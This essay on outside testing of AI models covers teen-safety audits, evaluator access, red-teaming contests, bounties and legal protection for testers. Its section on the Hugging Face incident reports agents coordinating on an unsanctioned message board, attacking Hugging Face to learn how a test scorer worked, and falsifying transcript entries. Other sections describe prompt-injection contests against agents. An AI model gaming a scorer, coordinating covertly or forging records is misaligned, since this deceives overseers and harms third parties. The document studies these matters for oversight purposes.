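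This was a better design than CCDH's, because a before-and-after comparison is less sensitive to the choice of prompts: an unfairly difficult prompt should be just as difficult both times. Raj, in *OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*, gives results for 201 prompts that clinical experts thought should lead to crisis resources. ChatGPT named a crisis hotline in 33 per cent of its responses before the launch and 23 per cent after it. The share with any medical resource fell from 77 to 74 per cent. If the testers sent each prompt once before and once after, chance alone would produce a ten-point gap roughly one time in forty, but a three-point gap quite often. The evidence that hotline referrals became less common is therefore reasonably good, but the change in medical resources may be due to chance.

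Parents who link their account to a child's can ask ChatGPT to alert them to dangerous conversations. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alert arrived within an hour. They received four alerts over several weeks of wider testing. Some protections worked; for example, ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role play.

OpenAI disputed the method. A spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times (*ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*, 2026) that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. OpenAI also told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can arrive. The institute replied that it had confirmed with OpenAI beforehand that the features were live, and had tested accounts linked for both shorter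 and longer periods.

The objection has some force against the tests on new accounts. A parent would want to know about the three-hour wait, but a fault that lasts three hours is much less serious than a permanent one. Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think* adds that alerts came only on much older accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, which suggests that the system worked at least some of the time. But a three-hour delay can't easily explain why weeks of testing produced only four alerts. It is also unclear why linking a parent's account should affect whether the chatbot gives a child a hotline number. OpenAI and the institute could settle much of this by repeating the conversations on accounts that had been linked for a week and publishing each result.

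Common Sense Media also had an interest in the result. It sponsored Adam's Law, a California statute on chatbots and children that takes effect in July 2027, and the institute reported that ChatGPT failed tests tied to three of the law's requirements. But OpenAI had endorsed the same law, and the institute discloses funding from the OpenAI Foundation, so not all of its interests favoured a harsh verdict.

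Newsrooms want stories that attract readers, and they may also have financial dealings or disputes with the companies they cover. The Associated Press has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, and the parent organisation of the magazine Mother Jones is suing OpenAI over copyright. Both outlets disclosed these connections to their readers.

The usual safeguards are an editor who did not do the testing, a second person to check the labels, a chance for the company to reply and a correction if the story is wrong. In chatbot tests, reporting the number of attempts is at least as important, because readers need to know whether one terrible answer came from five questions or five thousand.

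### Nonprofit evaluators

Nonprofit evaluators investigate questions that need specialist skills, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or whether it deceives its users. They need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release. Some publish full reports on their own websites, while others' work may appear only as a few lines in a system card.

Developers often give outside evaluators very little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days to test the Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed its plans to fit the five days, then got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside testing from the industry group AI Evaluator Forum, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business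 days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products encourage "a cordial relationship" with them. It has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one project had close personal relationships with such staff. It says it takes no other payment from AI companies and controls its own research methods.

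Personal ties are difficult to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy that assesses the safety of complex systems, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers. An evaluator with no connections might also lack the knowledge to do the job. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR weighs a person's skills against possible bias, which seems more realistic than a ban.

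Evaluators' prior beliefs may bias them towards alarming conclusions. Redwood Research, for example, is a nonprofit that focuses on the risk of people losing control of AI systems. Someone who chooses to work there probably takes that risk seriously and might read too much into an ambiguous result. But Alex Mallen, a Redwood researcher, told NPR that there was fairly strong evidence that current systems do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals of their own, and called this "really good news". Readers can put more trust in evaluators who publish reassuring results as well as alarming ones.

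### The investigation after the Hugging Face attack

METR and Redwood faced most of these difficulties at once in the summer of 2026, when they investigated OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face. They were examining a past incident rather than red-teaming, but their investigation shows how much outsiders can learn when a developer gives them access, and what terms that access can come with.

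In July OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets can't be broken into in the way the instructions require. Agents given those targets looked for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and they took part even though they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

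Two METR researchers and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, though OpenAI had planned for two days. On the first visit the team studied roughly 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion, which could have left out agents that behaved differently. After the team noted the limits of this material in its draft reports, OpenAI invited it back twice and provided a much larger set. The researchers ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its author. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the main message board.

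Many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, far more than three people could read in six days. The team therefore gave most of the reading to other AI agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The reading agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with mistakes that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept the attacking agents' view of events. METR found no specific case of lying but could not rule it out. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, later wrote that the outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones reports.

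Agents had also falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the underlying transcripts. The cases the team found were all small, obvious experiments, but more skilful forgeries would have been harder to spot. The number of messages is probably the most reliable finding, because the team had a copy of the message board itself. The explanation of the agents' behaviour is less certain, because it depended more on extracts and summaries chosen by AI.

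OpenAI also had a large say in what the team examined and published. It set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier message boards that agents had used during training and a later breach of OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one added at OpenAI's request, but none covered the company's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it commented on structure, emphasis and tone. The team kept the right to describe the terms of its work and to state whether important information was missing. It reported that, apart from the removals marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the team's conclusions. METR accepted no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

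In a footnote, METR admitted that it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this had influenced its judgement during drafting, editing and redaction. It stood by its substantive conclusions. Evaluators rarely confirm that such concerns affected their decisions, though people often suspect them of softening reports to protect their access. The admission also gives readers some protection by warning them that the wording may be gentler than the evidence warrants.

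A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for "these extremely restrictive terms" and wanted investigators to have access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. METR had called for a more ambitious investigation in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thought a full inquiry could take weeks or months and should examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work.

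The short investigation was still worthwhile. Nobody outside OpenAI could have read the agents' reasoning without the company's consent, and the visiting investigators got more data by pointing out what was missing. They also kept most of their opinions out of the report. One of them called the incident "a major warning shot" in a separate essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which was marked as a personal view. Readers who disagree with that view can still use the report's findings.

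### Who is able to test independently

Most of the organisations described so far work in the United States or Britain. The testers who posed as teenagers for Common Sense Media used accounts based in the San Francisco Bay Area, and CCDH's three imaginary children also lived in the United States. Their results are weak evidence of what ChatGPT would tell a child in Nairobi who writes in Kiswahili.

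Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined 12 projects from 2022 to 2025 to see who controls AI testing in Africa. They distinguished control over a test's design, including what counts as harm and how to score it, from control over the resources it needs, namely computers, data, money and access to models. African teams often controlled the design but not the resources. Three of the projects, for example, were African-led but relied on resources that others controlled, such as temporary free credits from technology companies. Adan and colleagues rated all three as only partially independent.

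Only two projects rated high, one by the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI and one by a South African team called SAfriSenti. Both were modest studies of language software, not attacks on a leading company's chatbot. SAfriSenti used its institutions' own hardware, some rented computing and volunteers to label the data, so independence need not be expensive. A shortage of computing power is a real problem in Africa, though not the only one. A UN estimate cited by Adan and colleagues suggests that only 5 per cent of people working in AI there have the computing power they need. But a Spanish-led study of software that reads fetal ultrasounds ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, using scans from hospitals in five African countries. African clinicians and researchers were credited for collecting the images but had no part in the design or analysis.

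The same division appeared when governments tested models together. Adan and colleagues traced what each of the ten members of an international network of AI safety institutes did in three exercises the network ran. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute began by labelling and analysing answers in Kiswahili, and by the third exercise it was writing new tasks about fraud and phishing, but there is no record of it running a model. There is no record of Canada's institute running one either, so national wealth can't be the whole explanation. Both countries may have chosen these roles.

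Who controls a test can affect its results. In the third exercise, automatic judging was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India had no institute in the network and Kenya had no control over the scoring tools, so the people most likely to notice a wrong score were poorly placed to correct it. The records can't show that this caused the errors.

Adan and colleagues worked from public documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's. They also acknowledge that their definition of independence includes being able to run and repeat a test, so the link they found between independence and control of resources is partly true by definition. Their more useful finding is that letting a team design the test never made the team more than partly independent. They recommend giving participants direct access to models, at least one part of the work to lead, and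 several years of funding.

Persona tests would be the easiest kind for other organisations to adopt. CCDH needed three free accounts, 60 prompts, 1,200 calls to a commercial service and people to read the answers. A newsroom in Nairobi or Hyderabad could run similar tests in its readers' languages without waiting for a developer to provide a private copy of the model.

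## Red-teaming led by hobbyists and the wider public

Public red-teaming takes three forms, which differ mainly in who sets the rules. Many people attack AI models uninvited, while others enter contests or report flaws for money.

Hobbyists who jailbreak models uninvited lead their own tests, although the developer may suspend their accounts. They choose the model, the method and when to stop, and usually share the results online. The public also takes part in contests and bug bounties, but a sponsor usually leads these. In a public contest, an organiser picks the models, writes the tasks, sets the deadline and judges the entries. In a bug bounty, a company makes a standing offer to pay outsiders for flaws reported under set rules, and decides which flaws qualify and how much to pay for each.

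### What moves hobbyists

In *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) give the most detailed account of hobbyists' motives. They interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They began with the people who posted most about attacking language models, then asked each to suggest others. The interviewees included professors, software engineers, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Some worked on companies' red teams, so not all were hobbyists.

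Most of the interviewees attacked models in their own time, mainly because they enjoyed it. One said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Another described losing an hour or two to a question he hadn't really meant to explore. Many also worried about harm. One wanted the public to understand that the head of OpenAI did not have the technology under control, and that its safeguards would fail against a clever opponent. Another wanted to warn developers not to build some products while prompt injection had no fix.

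Outside rewards mattered too. One interviewee hoped someone would hire him to do this work, and another had written a post about ChatGPT that reached 100,000 people.

These motives probably affect what hobbyists look for. Somebody who wants an audience will prefer a funny or shocking answer to a dull flaw in how the furniture chatbot handles refunds. Several interviewees doubted that the offensive remarks that get the most press coverage were the most harmful failures. Hobbyists' posts are good evidence that a failure is possible, but the number of posts about it is a poor measure of how much it matters.

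The interviewees shared their discoveries on Twitter, on Reddit and in private chat groups, and were careful to credit one another. Examples of failures appeared within hours of each big company's release of a new model, and even professional red-teamers borrowed ideas from Twitter. But most interviewees did not systematically record their prompts or the model's answers, though many thought they should. A developer who finds one of their screenshots may be unable to tell which version of the model produced the answer or how many attempts it took.

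Inie and colleagues acknowledge that interviewees were unlikely to admit to anything illegal. They also defined red-teaming as non-malicious, so their finding that red-teamers mean well is partly true by definition. Their sample was mostly male. They approached twelve people who were not men, but only four agreed to an interview. The large prize contests came after the study and may attract people with other motives.

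Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at a games company, is one of those later contestants. *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, an article in a regional edition of Forbes, reports that he started jailbreaking for fun. He had never been a great believer in AI and sometimes found it funny to watch a model fail. In almost a year he took part in more than 1,000 challenges on the contest platform of the red-teaming company Gray Swan and earned $10,000. That is less than $10 a challenge, so money is unlikely to be his main reason. He came to think the work was important because anyone in the world can now use very powerful models, and some people try to do harm with them.

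### The public contests

In May 2023 the White House announced that leading developers would take part in a public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference that August. Stormrae (2026), a company that runs its own contests, reports that roughly 2,500 people participated. The announcement drew wide attention to the idea that company employees should not be the only people who decide how a chatbot may behave.

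Public bodies then tried smaller events. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes three exercises that Humane Intelligence ran in late 2024, each with a government partner. The first, with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser get its facts wrong and a film guide reveal spoilers. The organisers drew on the 30 highest scorers to form two teams for the second exercise, held at a security conference that October, where they attacked office software that four companies had volunteered. The third exercise, with a Singapore government agency, tested for cultural bias in nine countries and languages.

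The paper argues that other governments could copy these exercises, but it does not report how many flaws participants found. Several of its authors work for the organisations that ran the exercises. The paper is good evidence that a public body can recruit a varied team, but weak evidence that such a team would find more flaws than a developer's own staff.

Gray Swan's contests are larger and have produced more published results. Gray Swan held its first in September and October 2024. A much larger one, in March and April 2025, had sponsors including UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how contestants attacked AI agents in 44 simulated jobs, such as handling medical records or shopping for a customer. The organisers hid the names of the 22 models and released new tasks each week. An AI system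 judged the entries within moments, and contestants could appeal to experts at the British and American government institutes. Every model failed repeatedly, and on every type of harmful behaviour the organisers had set as a target.

Dziemian and colleagues ran another large contest in late 2025 and reported it in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). Contestants hid instructions in emails, web pages or computer code that an agent would read. To score, they usually had to make the agent do something harmful without its user noticing. Of the 13 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5 per cent, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5 per cent.

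In Stormrae's contest, people tried to talk a single AI agent into giving up the cryptocurrency it held. The company announced the results in March 2026.

| Contest | Participants | Attempts | Attempts per person | Successes | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, autumn 2024 | 631 | 100,000 | About 160 | Not stated | $40,000 |
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | About 900 | Over 62,000 | $171,800 |
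| Gray Swan, late 2025 | 464 | 272,000 | About 590 | 8,648 | $40,000 |
| Stormrae, announced March 2026 | 14,959 | 64,526 | About 4 | 5 | Over $28,000 |

Stormrae's contest had by far the most participants but the fewest attempts. Its contestants averaged about four prompts each, while those in Gray Swan's late-2025 contest averaged almost 600 attempts. The number of participants is therefore a poor measure of how hard people searched. The success rates are not comparable either, because the contests set different tasks and counted success differently.

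Dziemian and colleagues let contestants see the whole conversation that their hidden text would enter, which a real attacker seldom could, and asked developers to switch off any separate safety filters. The results therefore describe the underlying models under conditions that favoured the attacker, and the products that customers use may be harder to attack.

Contests became more frequent in 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds of Gray Swan's prompt-injection contest in the first quarter and in April, June, July and August. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan relaunched its platform in October with $300,000 in prizes.

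### What a crowd adds

Numbers help most when an attack is hard to think of. Let *q* be the chance that any one tester thinks of a particular attack. If *n* testers work independently, the chance that at least one of them thinks of it is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If *q* is 0.005, or one in 200, a team of ten has about a 5 per cent chance of finding the attack, while a crowd of 464, the size of the late-2025 contest, has about a 90 per cent chance. A bigger crowd therefore raises *d*, the probability that a search catches a serious flaw.

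But testers rarely work independently of one another. One person interviewed by Inie and colleagues described a circle of perhaps a dozen active people on Twitter who kept adapting one another's ideas, as in improvised comedy. If all 464 contestants had read the same posts, they might find little more than a dozen people would. Newcomers from outside the circle are therefore especially valuable, because they are less likely to repeat what the regulars have tried.

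The results of the late-2025 contest support inviting many people while paying some attention to skill. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of very similar attacks that worked in at least three different settings each. Four people each produced one of those groups on their own. An organiser who invited only a few dozen testers might have missed some of these four. Most of the crowd, however, contributed much less than they did.

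One answer is to hold an open round first and then invite the best performers to a harder one, as Humane Intelligence did. This makes good use of limited places and expert supervision, but people who did well under the first round's scoring may not be the best at finding other kinds of flaw. Someone skilled at extracting film spoilers may not know how a pharmacist would misuse a chatbot. Keeping a few places for people with relevant experience would reduce this problem.

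Members of the public can also notice failures that a developer's staff would not recognise. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* argues that in-house teams tend to rely on the developer's categories of harm at the expense of those users might suggest. A local election official will know which wrong answer about a polling station could stop somebody from voting. A Telugu speaker can tell whether an insult is mild or vicious, which matters more when automatic judges are unreliable in Telugu.

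Persistence is another advantage. Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to attack in the late-2025 contest, yet contestants eventually succeeded on 13 of the 37 tasks in the main results. A company could use automated attackers to make as many attempts, but people who enjoy the work may keep inventing new approaches long after a paid tester would have stopped.

### Where crowds fall short

Crowds tend to choose the easiest targets. Feffer and colleagues found this among testers under time pressure, and prizes can make it worse. In spring 2025, Gray Swan awarded some prizes for speed and for the number of successes. A contestant who finds a trick that works on a weak model can earn more by repeating it on other tasks than by spending a week on a strong model. Gray Swan partly corrected for this by also rewarding the first person to break each model and by adding new tasks every week.

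The late-2025 contest hid the models' names and listed them in a different order for each contestant. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, which makes the comparison fairer. But contestants could move freely between models and tasks, so the amount of effort varied.

To reduce this problem, Dziemian and colleagues retried 2,679 successful attacks on the models in the contest. Claude Opus 4.5 was again the most resistant, with 2.5 per cent of the attacks succeeding, compared with 53 per cent for the Chinese model Qwen3 VL. This is better evidence for the ranking than the raw contest results, although most of the attacks had come from contestants attacking weaker models.

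The same experiment shows why counting successes is a poor way to award prizes. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time, but none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One successful attack on a strong model may therefore be more useful than a hundred on a weak one, because it may reveal a weakness in many developers' models rather than just one. A sponsor who wants to find serious flaws should pay much more for breaking the hardest targets.

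Duplicate entries make more work for reviewers. The organisers of the late-2025 contest removed exact copies, but an attack with one word changed still counted as new. One of the four individuals mentioned above contributed 63 nearly identical successes across 21 tasks and nine models. When Dziemian and colleagues sorted all the attempts by approach, they found only 27 broad strategies. The 8,648 successes therefore represent far fewer separate flaws.

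Some successes were also partly luck. The organisers scored each attack only once per model, and many successful attacks failed when the team repeated them on the same model. A developer should repeat an attack several times before deciding how serious it is.

People who enter open contests tend to like puzzles, have free time and feel comfortable with computers, so they do not represent the wider public. Forbes describes the roughly 15,000 people on Gray Swan's platform as security experts. They are good stand-ins for a determined attacker but poor ones for a worried parent asking a furniture company's chatbot about a wardrobe, so their success rate cannot show how often ordinary customers will come to harm.

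Participants' influence is also limited. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues draw on 26 interviews and observations at three public events, including DEF CON in 2023. They found that the public could usually test a system only after a company had built it. Participants might show that the furniture chatbot refunds the wrong people, but nobody would have asked them whether a chatbot should decide refunds at all. Singh and colleagues want people's everyday experience of harm to count early in development, when a company can still change its plans.

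They also think that these events help to teach the public what AI models do badly. Someone who gets false travel advice from a chatbot at an event may be more careful when using one to plan a holiday. That is a benefit even if the developer learns nothing new, but organisers should not present it as evidence that the model is safer. One of the two organisations behind the study had helped to host the DEF CON event, so its researchers knew public red-teaming well and had some reason to view it favourably.

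### Bounties and prizes

A bounty suits rare and serious flaws better than a contest, because it has no closing date and can pay a large sum for a single report. Ticong (2026) reports in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* that OpenAI raised its top reward to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws in November 2026. Gray Swan's contestants shared almost exactly the same amount in spring 2025 for more than 62,000 successful attacks.

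The rules for who gets paid matter as much as the size of the reward. Paying only the first person to report a flaw saves the sponsor from paying repeatedly for the same discovery, but the others who found it have worked for nothing and may not come back. If the sponsor pays everyone, people have a reason to share their discoveries with each other before reporting them. A sponsor might pay the first reporter in full and give a small sum to anyone who adds useful detail, such as a second model with the same flaw.

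Sponsors also have to define a valid flaw narrowly enough for judges to agree, yet broadly enough to include flaws nobody expected. The software company could set fixed rewards for refunds and leaked addresses, and reserve part of the budget for harmful failures it hadn't listed. An independent judge would make those unlisted rewards more credible, since the company might otherwise rule such failures out of scope to avoid paying. Testers should also check whether the terms allow them to publish their findings.

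Prizes can encourage people to keep going. The security company CrowdStrike ran a contest with $100,000 in prizes in August and September 2026 and put $70,000 of the money into the last of three stages. This gave contestants less reason to stop after an easy win. But one large prize can discourage beginners, who may reasonably expect a professional to win it.

Gray Swan tries to bring in newcomers by other means. Its *Proving Ground* offers weekly challenges and a public record of each person's results, which can help people find paid work. Its *Latest News* presents the October relaunch as a way to make red-teaming accessible to people of all backgrounds. Both could widen the pool of red-teamers, although a weekly challenge may also train newcomers to attack models the same way everyone else does.

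New participants matter even more for a bounty than for a contest, because a bounty can run for years. Early testers find the flaws that suit their skills and are then less likely to find more. Raising the reward may persuade the same people to search longer, but if they have run out of ideas, spending the same money on advertising the bounty to nurses or Kiswahili speakers might do more good.

### Looking after the testers

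A successful red-teamer may have to read or watch something horrible. Gray Swan's platform has hosted contests involving violent and unlawful content, as well as images. The most successful contestants are likely to see the most disturbing material, and prizes for quantity encourage them to keep looking.

The harm can also be personal. One man told Inie and colleagues that he had been testing a counselling chatbot by telling it about his own fairly ordinary problems, and it suggested that he should kill himself. An employee who received that answer could at least talk to a manager or take a break, but a hobbyist alone at home may have nobody to tell except an online chat group, whose members might find it funny.

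Contest organisers often restrict entry to adults, as in NIST's exercise and CrowdStrike's contest. This doesn't protect adults who see too much disturbing material. Organisers could also warn people before each task, let them skip subjects without losing their place in the rankings, blur images by default and pay for a counsellor whom contestants can call. A low daily limit on entries would help too, especially when leaderboard rank depends on the number of successes.

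Choosing suitable tasks may be the simplest way to protect participants from upsetting material. In the NIST exercise, participants could show that a safeguard had failed by getting the model to reveal the end of a film. In contests with AI agents, success often means getting an agent to make a simulated payment to the wrong account, which is unlikely to upset anyone. Developers still need to test for violent or sexual material, but it makes more sense to give that work to trained people with proper support than to members of the public in a weekend competition.

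### Paid testing or publicity

One argument for paying the public is cost. Prizes in Gray Swan's spring and late-2025 contests both came to about $86 per participant, or less than $3 per successful attack in the first and less than $5 in the second. These figures exclude staff and computing, and because the successes included duplicates, each distinct flaw cost much more. Even so, no developer could hire 2,000 testers for a month at $86 each.

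The low cost also raises a fairness concern, because sponsors get a great deal of unpaid work from people who win nothing. According to Forbes, Gray Swan uses contest data to train commercial products that attack and protect AI models, and in 2026 investors valued the company at $200 million. Many contestants may be happy with the fun and the chance of a prize, but they should know before they enter that their attempts may become part of a product. It would be fairer to pay a modest fee for useful failed attempts as well as prizes for successes.

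Critics can also reasonably call some contests advertising. CrowdStrike's announcement directed readers to its own AI security product. Stormrae called its contest record-breaking and used the announcement to promote the next one, which it said had a waiting list of 180,000 people. Players could buy credits, and 70 per cent of that money went into the prize pool, so contestants funded part of the prize. A company that reports only five successes in 64,526 attempts can make its agent sound almost unbeatable, even though the average player gave up after about four prompts.

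Claims about size are also common. Zou and colleagues called their 2025 contest the largest of its kind to date. Reflection said the same of a three-week bounty in late 2026, which it helped pay for and in which it entered its own model. Such claims are harmless if the organisers publish enough for readers to judge the work, but having many participants does not make up for an easy test.

Gray Swan's late-2025 contest did better in this respect. The organisers hid the models' names from contestants and published every model's failure rate, including those of models from other companies that had helped with the event. This makes the result less suspicious than it might look, given that Anthropic proposed the contest and commented on its design, and an Anthropic model came first. The organisers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and gave the full set to two government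 institutes. One of those institutes, CAISI, is part of NIST, which says such contests offer a unique way to assess security under adversarial pressure.

A company that invites the public to attack its product may want both publicity and useful results. Its later actions are better evidence of its intentions. For example, it could retest later versions with the same attacks and publish the change. Dziemian and colleagues did a small version of this when they ran their 2,679 attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest. The attacks worked 16 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google may have made that improvement for reasons unrelated to the contest, and the newer model may have weaknesses that the old attacks don't expose, so the next step would be to have new participants attack it.

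## Permission and legal protection for testing from outside

Contestants and bounty hunters attack AI systems with a sponsor's permission. Someone who tests a chatbot uninvited usually has only an ordinary account, which requires accepting the developer's terms of service. Those terms bind users to a usage policy that lists what they may not ask for. A tester who wants to know whether a chatbot will write hate speech has to ask it for hate speech, which breaks those terms. The developer may then close the account or, in principle, sue.

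In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that most leading developers' terms prohibited tests of this kind. They knew of public-interest researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and, most often, the image company Midjourney. They withheld most details to protect the people involved, so readers can't judge whether those suspensions were fair.

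In one public case, Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's authors, reported that Midjourney's image generator produced close copies of copyrighted work. Midjourney banned him twice, but he opened two more accounts and finished the project. Suspensions without refunds can soon cost a tester hundreds of dollars.

Other researchers change their plans. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) cites a study of jailbreaks that left the Chinese chatbot Ernie out of its main tests, partly because repeated failed attempts led to suspension. Longpre and colleagues add that some researchers choose milder subjects, or test text rather than images, to avoid trouble. That claim comes from informal conversations among people who went ahead with their research, so it leaves out anyone who gave up.

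### Two American laws

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 allows companies to sue people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. It suits break-ins better than chatbot tests, since a tester normally logs in with a valid password. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), ruling that a police officer had not exceeded his authorised access by misusing a database he was entitled to search. That should help a tester who uses an account for a forbidden purpose, but the Court left open whether a limit that exists only in a contract can determine what access is authorised. A tester who opens a new account after a ban is probably in a weaker position, because the company has clearly withdrawn its permission.

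The law also has criminal penalties. The Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. The policy also may not cover tests for racial bias or bad medical advice. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the bug-bounty company HackerOne, said that it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

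The second law is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Every three years the Library of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one that would let researchers study bias in generative AI. Academics and industry groups asked the Office to widen it to cover research on harmful or untrustworthy behaviour in general. Senator Mark Warner and a section of the Justice Department backed an exemption. The government's telecommunications agency did too, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

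The Register recommended refusal, and the Library agreed in October 2024, as Levy, in *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*, reports. The reasons were better news for testers than the result. The U.S. Copyright Office considered three barriers that researchers said they had to get past:

- **Logins.** Most federal trial courts that have considered the point have held that entering a valid password is not circumvention, even if the user lacks permission.
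- **Limits on the number of requests.** A tester who waits between requests is complying with the limit.
- **Safeguards against harmful answers.** These don't work like a lock, because an almost endless variety of prompts gets through without any key. A jailbreak is a cleverly worded prompt, and nothing in the evidence suggested that the system processes it differently from any other.

The Office concluded that the companies' control of their own platforms, rather than section 1201, was probably hindering the researchers. An exemption would not change that control. The Office quoted Longpre and colleagues, who had written that legal protection does not prevent suspensions.

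Testers can now cite the U.S. Copyright Office's opinion that ordinary jailbreaking probably does not violate Section 1201. But courts need not follow it, and the Office stressed that the evidence was thin and that it was not approving the conduct. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that breaking encryption for research unrelated to security probably remains illegal. The Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* sorts the next round of requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes and sets 7 December 2026 as the deadline for the first comments. Any exemption would start in October 2027.

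### Two disputes over outside research

In July 2023, X Corp., which owns the social network X, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over its reports on hate speech on the platform. The center later tested ChatGPT by posing as 13-year-olds. X alleged that the center had collected posts automatically, in breach of the terms of service, and had used someone else's login to reach a data service. X blamed the reports for the loss of tens of millions of dollars in advertising.

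A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024 after concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. X said it would appeal. The judge relied partly on a California law against suits that aim to silence critics, and not every state has such a law. X had chosen not to sue for defamation, so it never had to show that the reports were false. A company can attack accurate research in the same way by suing over its terms of service.

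Even a failed lawsuit can frighten researchers. Longpre and colleagues cite a November 2023 press report in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X for fear that its owner, Elon Musk, might sue them.

The other dispute began when the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. The newspaper's evidence included answers in which a model had repeated its articles almost word for word. In February 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case and claimed that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products. By this it meant that the person had made tens of thousands of attempts to get such answers, using prompts that broke the terms of use.

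Despite the accusation, the judge let the newspaper's main copyright claims go ahead in spring 2025. The ruling did not settle whether such prompts amount to hacking, because OpenAI's arguments for dismissal were about copyright and related claims. OpenAI was right that the number of attempts matters, but that is a reason to publish the number. Calling the work hacking suggests a crime, and a freelance tester without the newspaper's lawyers might well have stopped testing.

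### The proposal for a safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues want developers to make two promises, the first of which is a legal safe harbour. A developer would agree not to sue anyone who tests in good faith and follows its published rules. It would treat this testing as authorised under the computer-access law and waive any of its terms that forbid it. If someone else sued the tester, the developer would make known that the research was done in good faith.

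The second promise is a technical safe harbour, which protects the tester's account. The developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, even if it might embarrass the developer. It would also offer an independently reviewed programme for researchers, hear appeals against suspensions and restore accounts it had closed by mistake.

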